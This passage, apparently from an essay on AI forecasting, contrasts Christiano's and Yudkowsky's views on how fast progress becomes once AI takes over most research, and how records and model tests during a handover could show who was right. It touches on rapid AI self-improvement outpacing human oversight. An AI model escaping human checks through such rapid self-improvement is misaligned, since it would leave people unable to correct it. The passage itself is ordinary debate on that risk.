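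On that basis, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how fast progress will be when AI takes over most research from people, which should happen before superintelligence. Christiano's 2021 argument implies that progress will then be only about twice as fast as before, and that the next doubling will take months. Yudkowsky expects little time between AI that can barely improve itself and AI that is extremely good at it. If the handover lasted several months, records of whether people or AI did the research, and tests of every internal model, could show who was right. A handover lasting an hour would show that Yudkowsky was right, but nobody could use that result.
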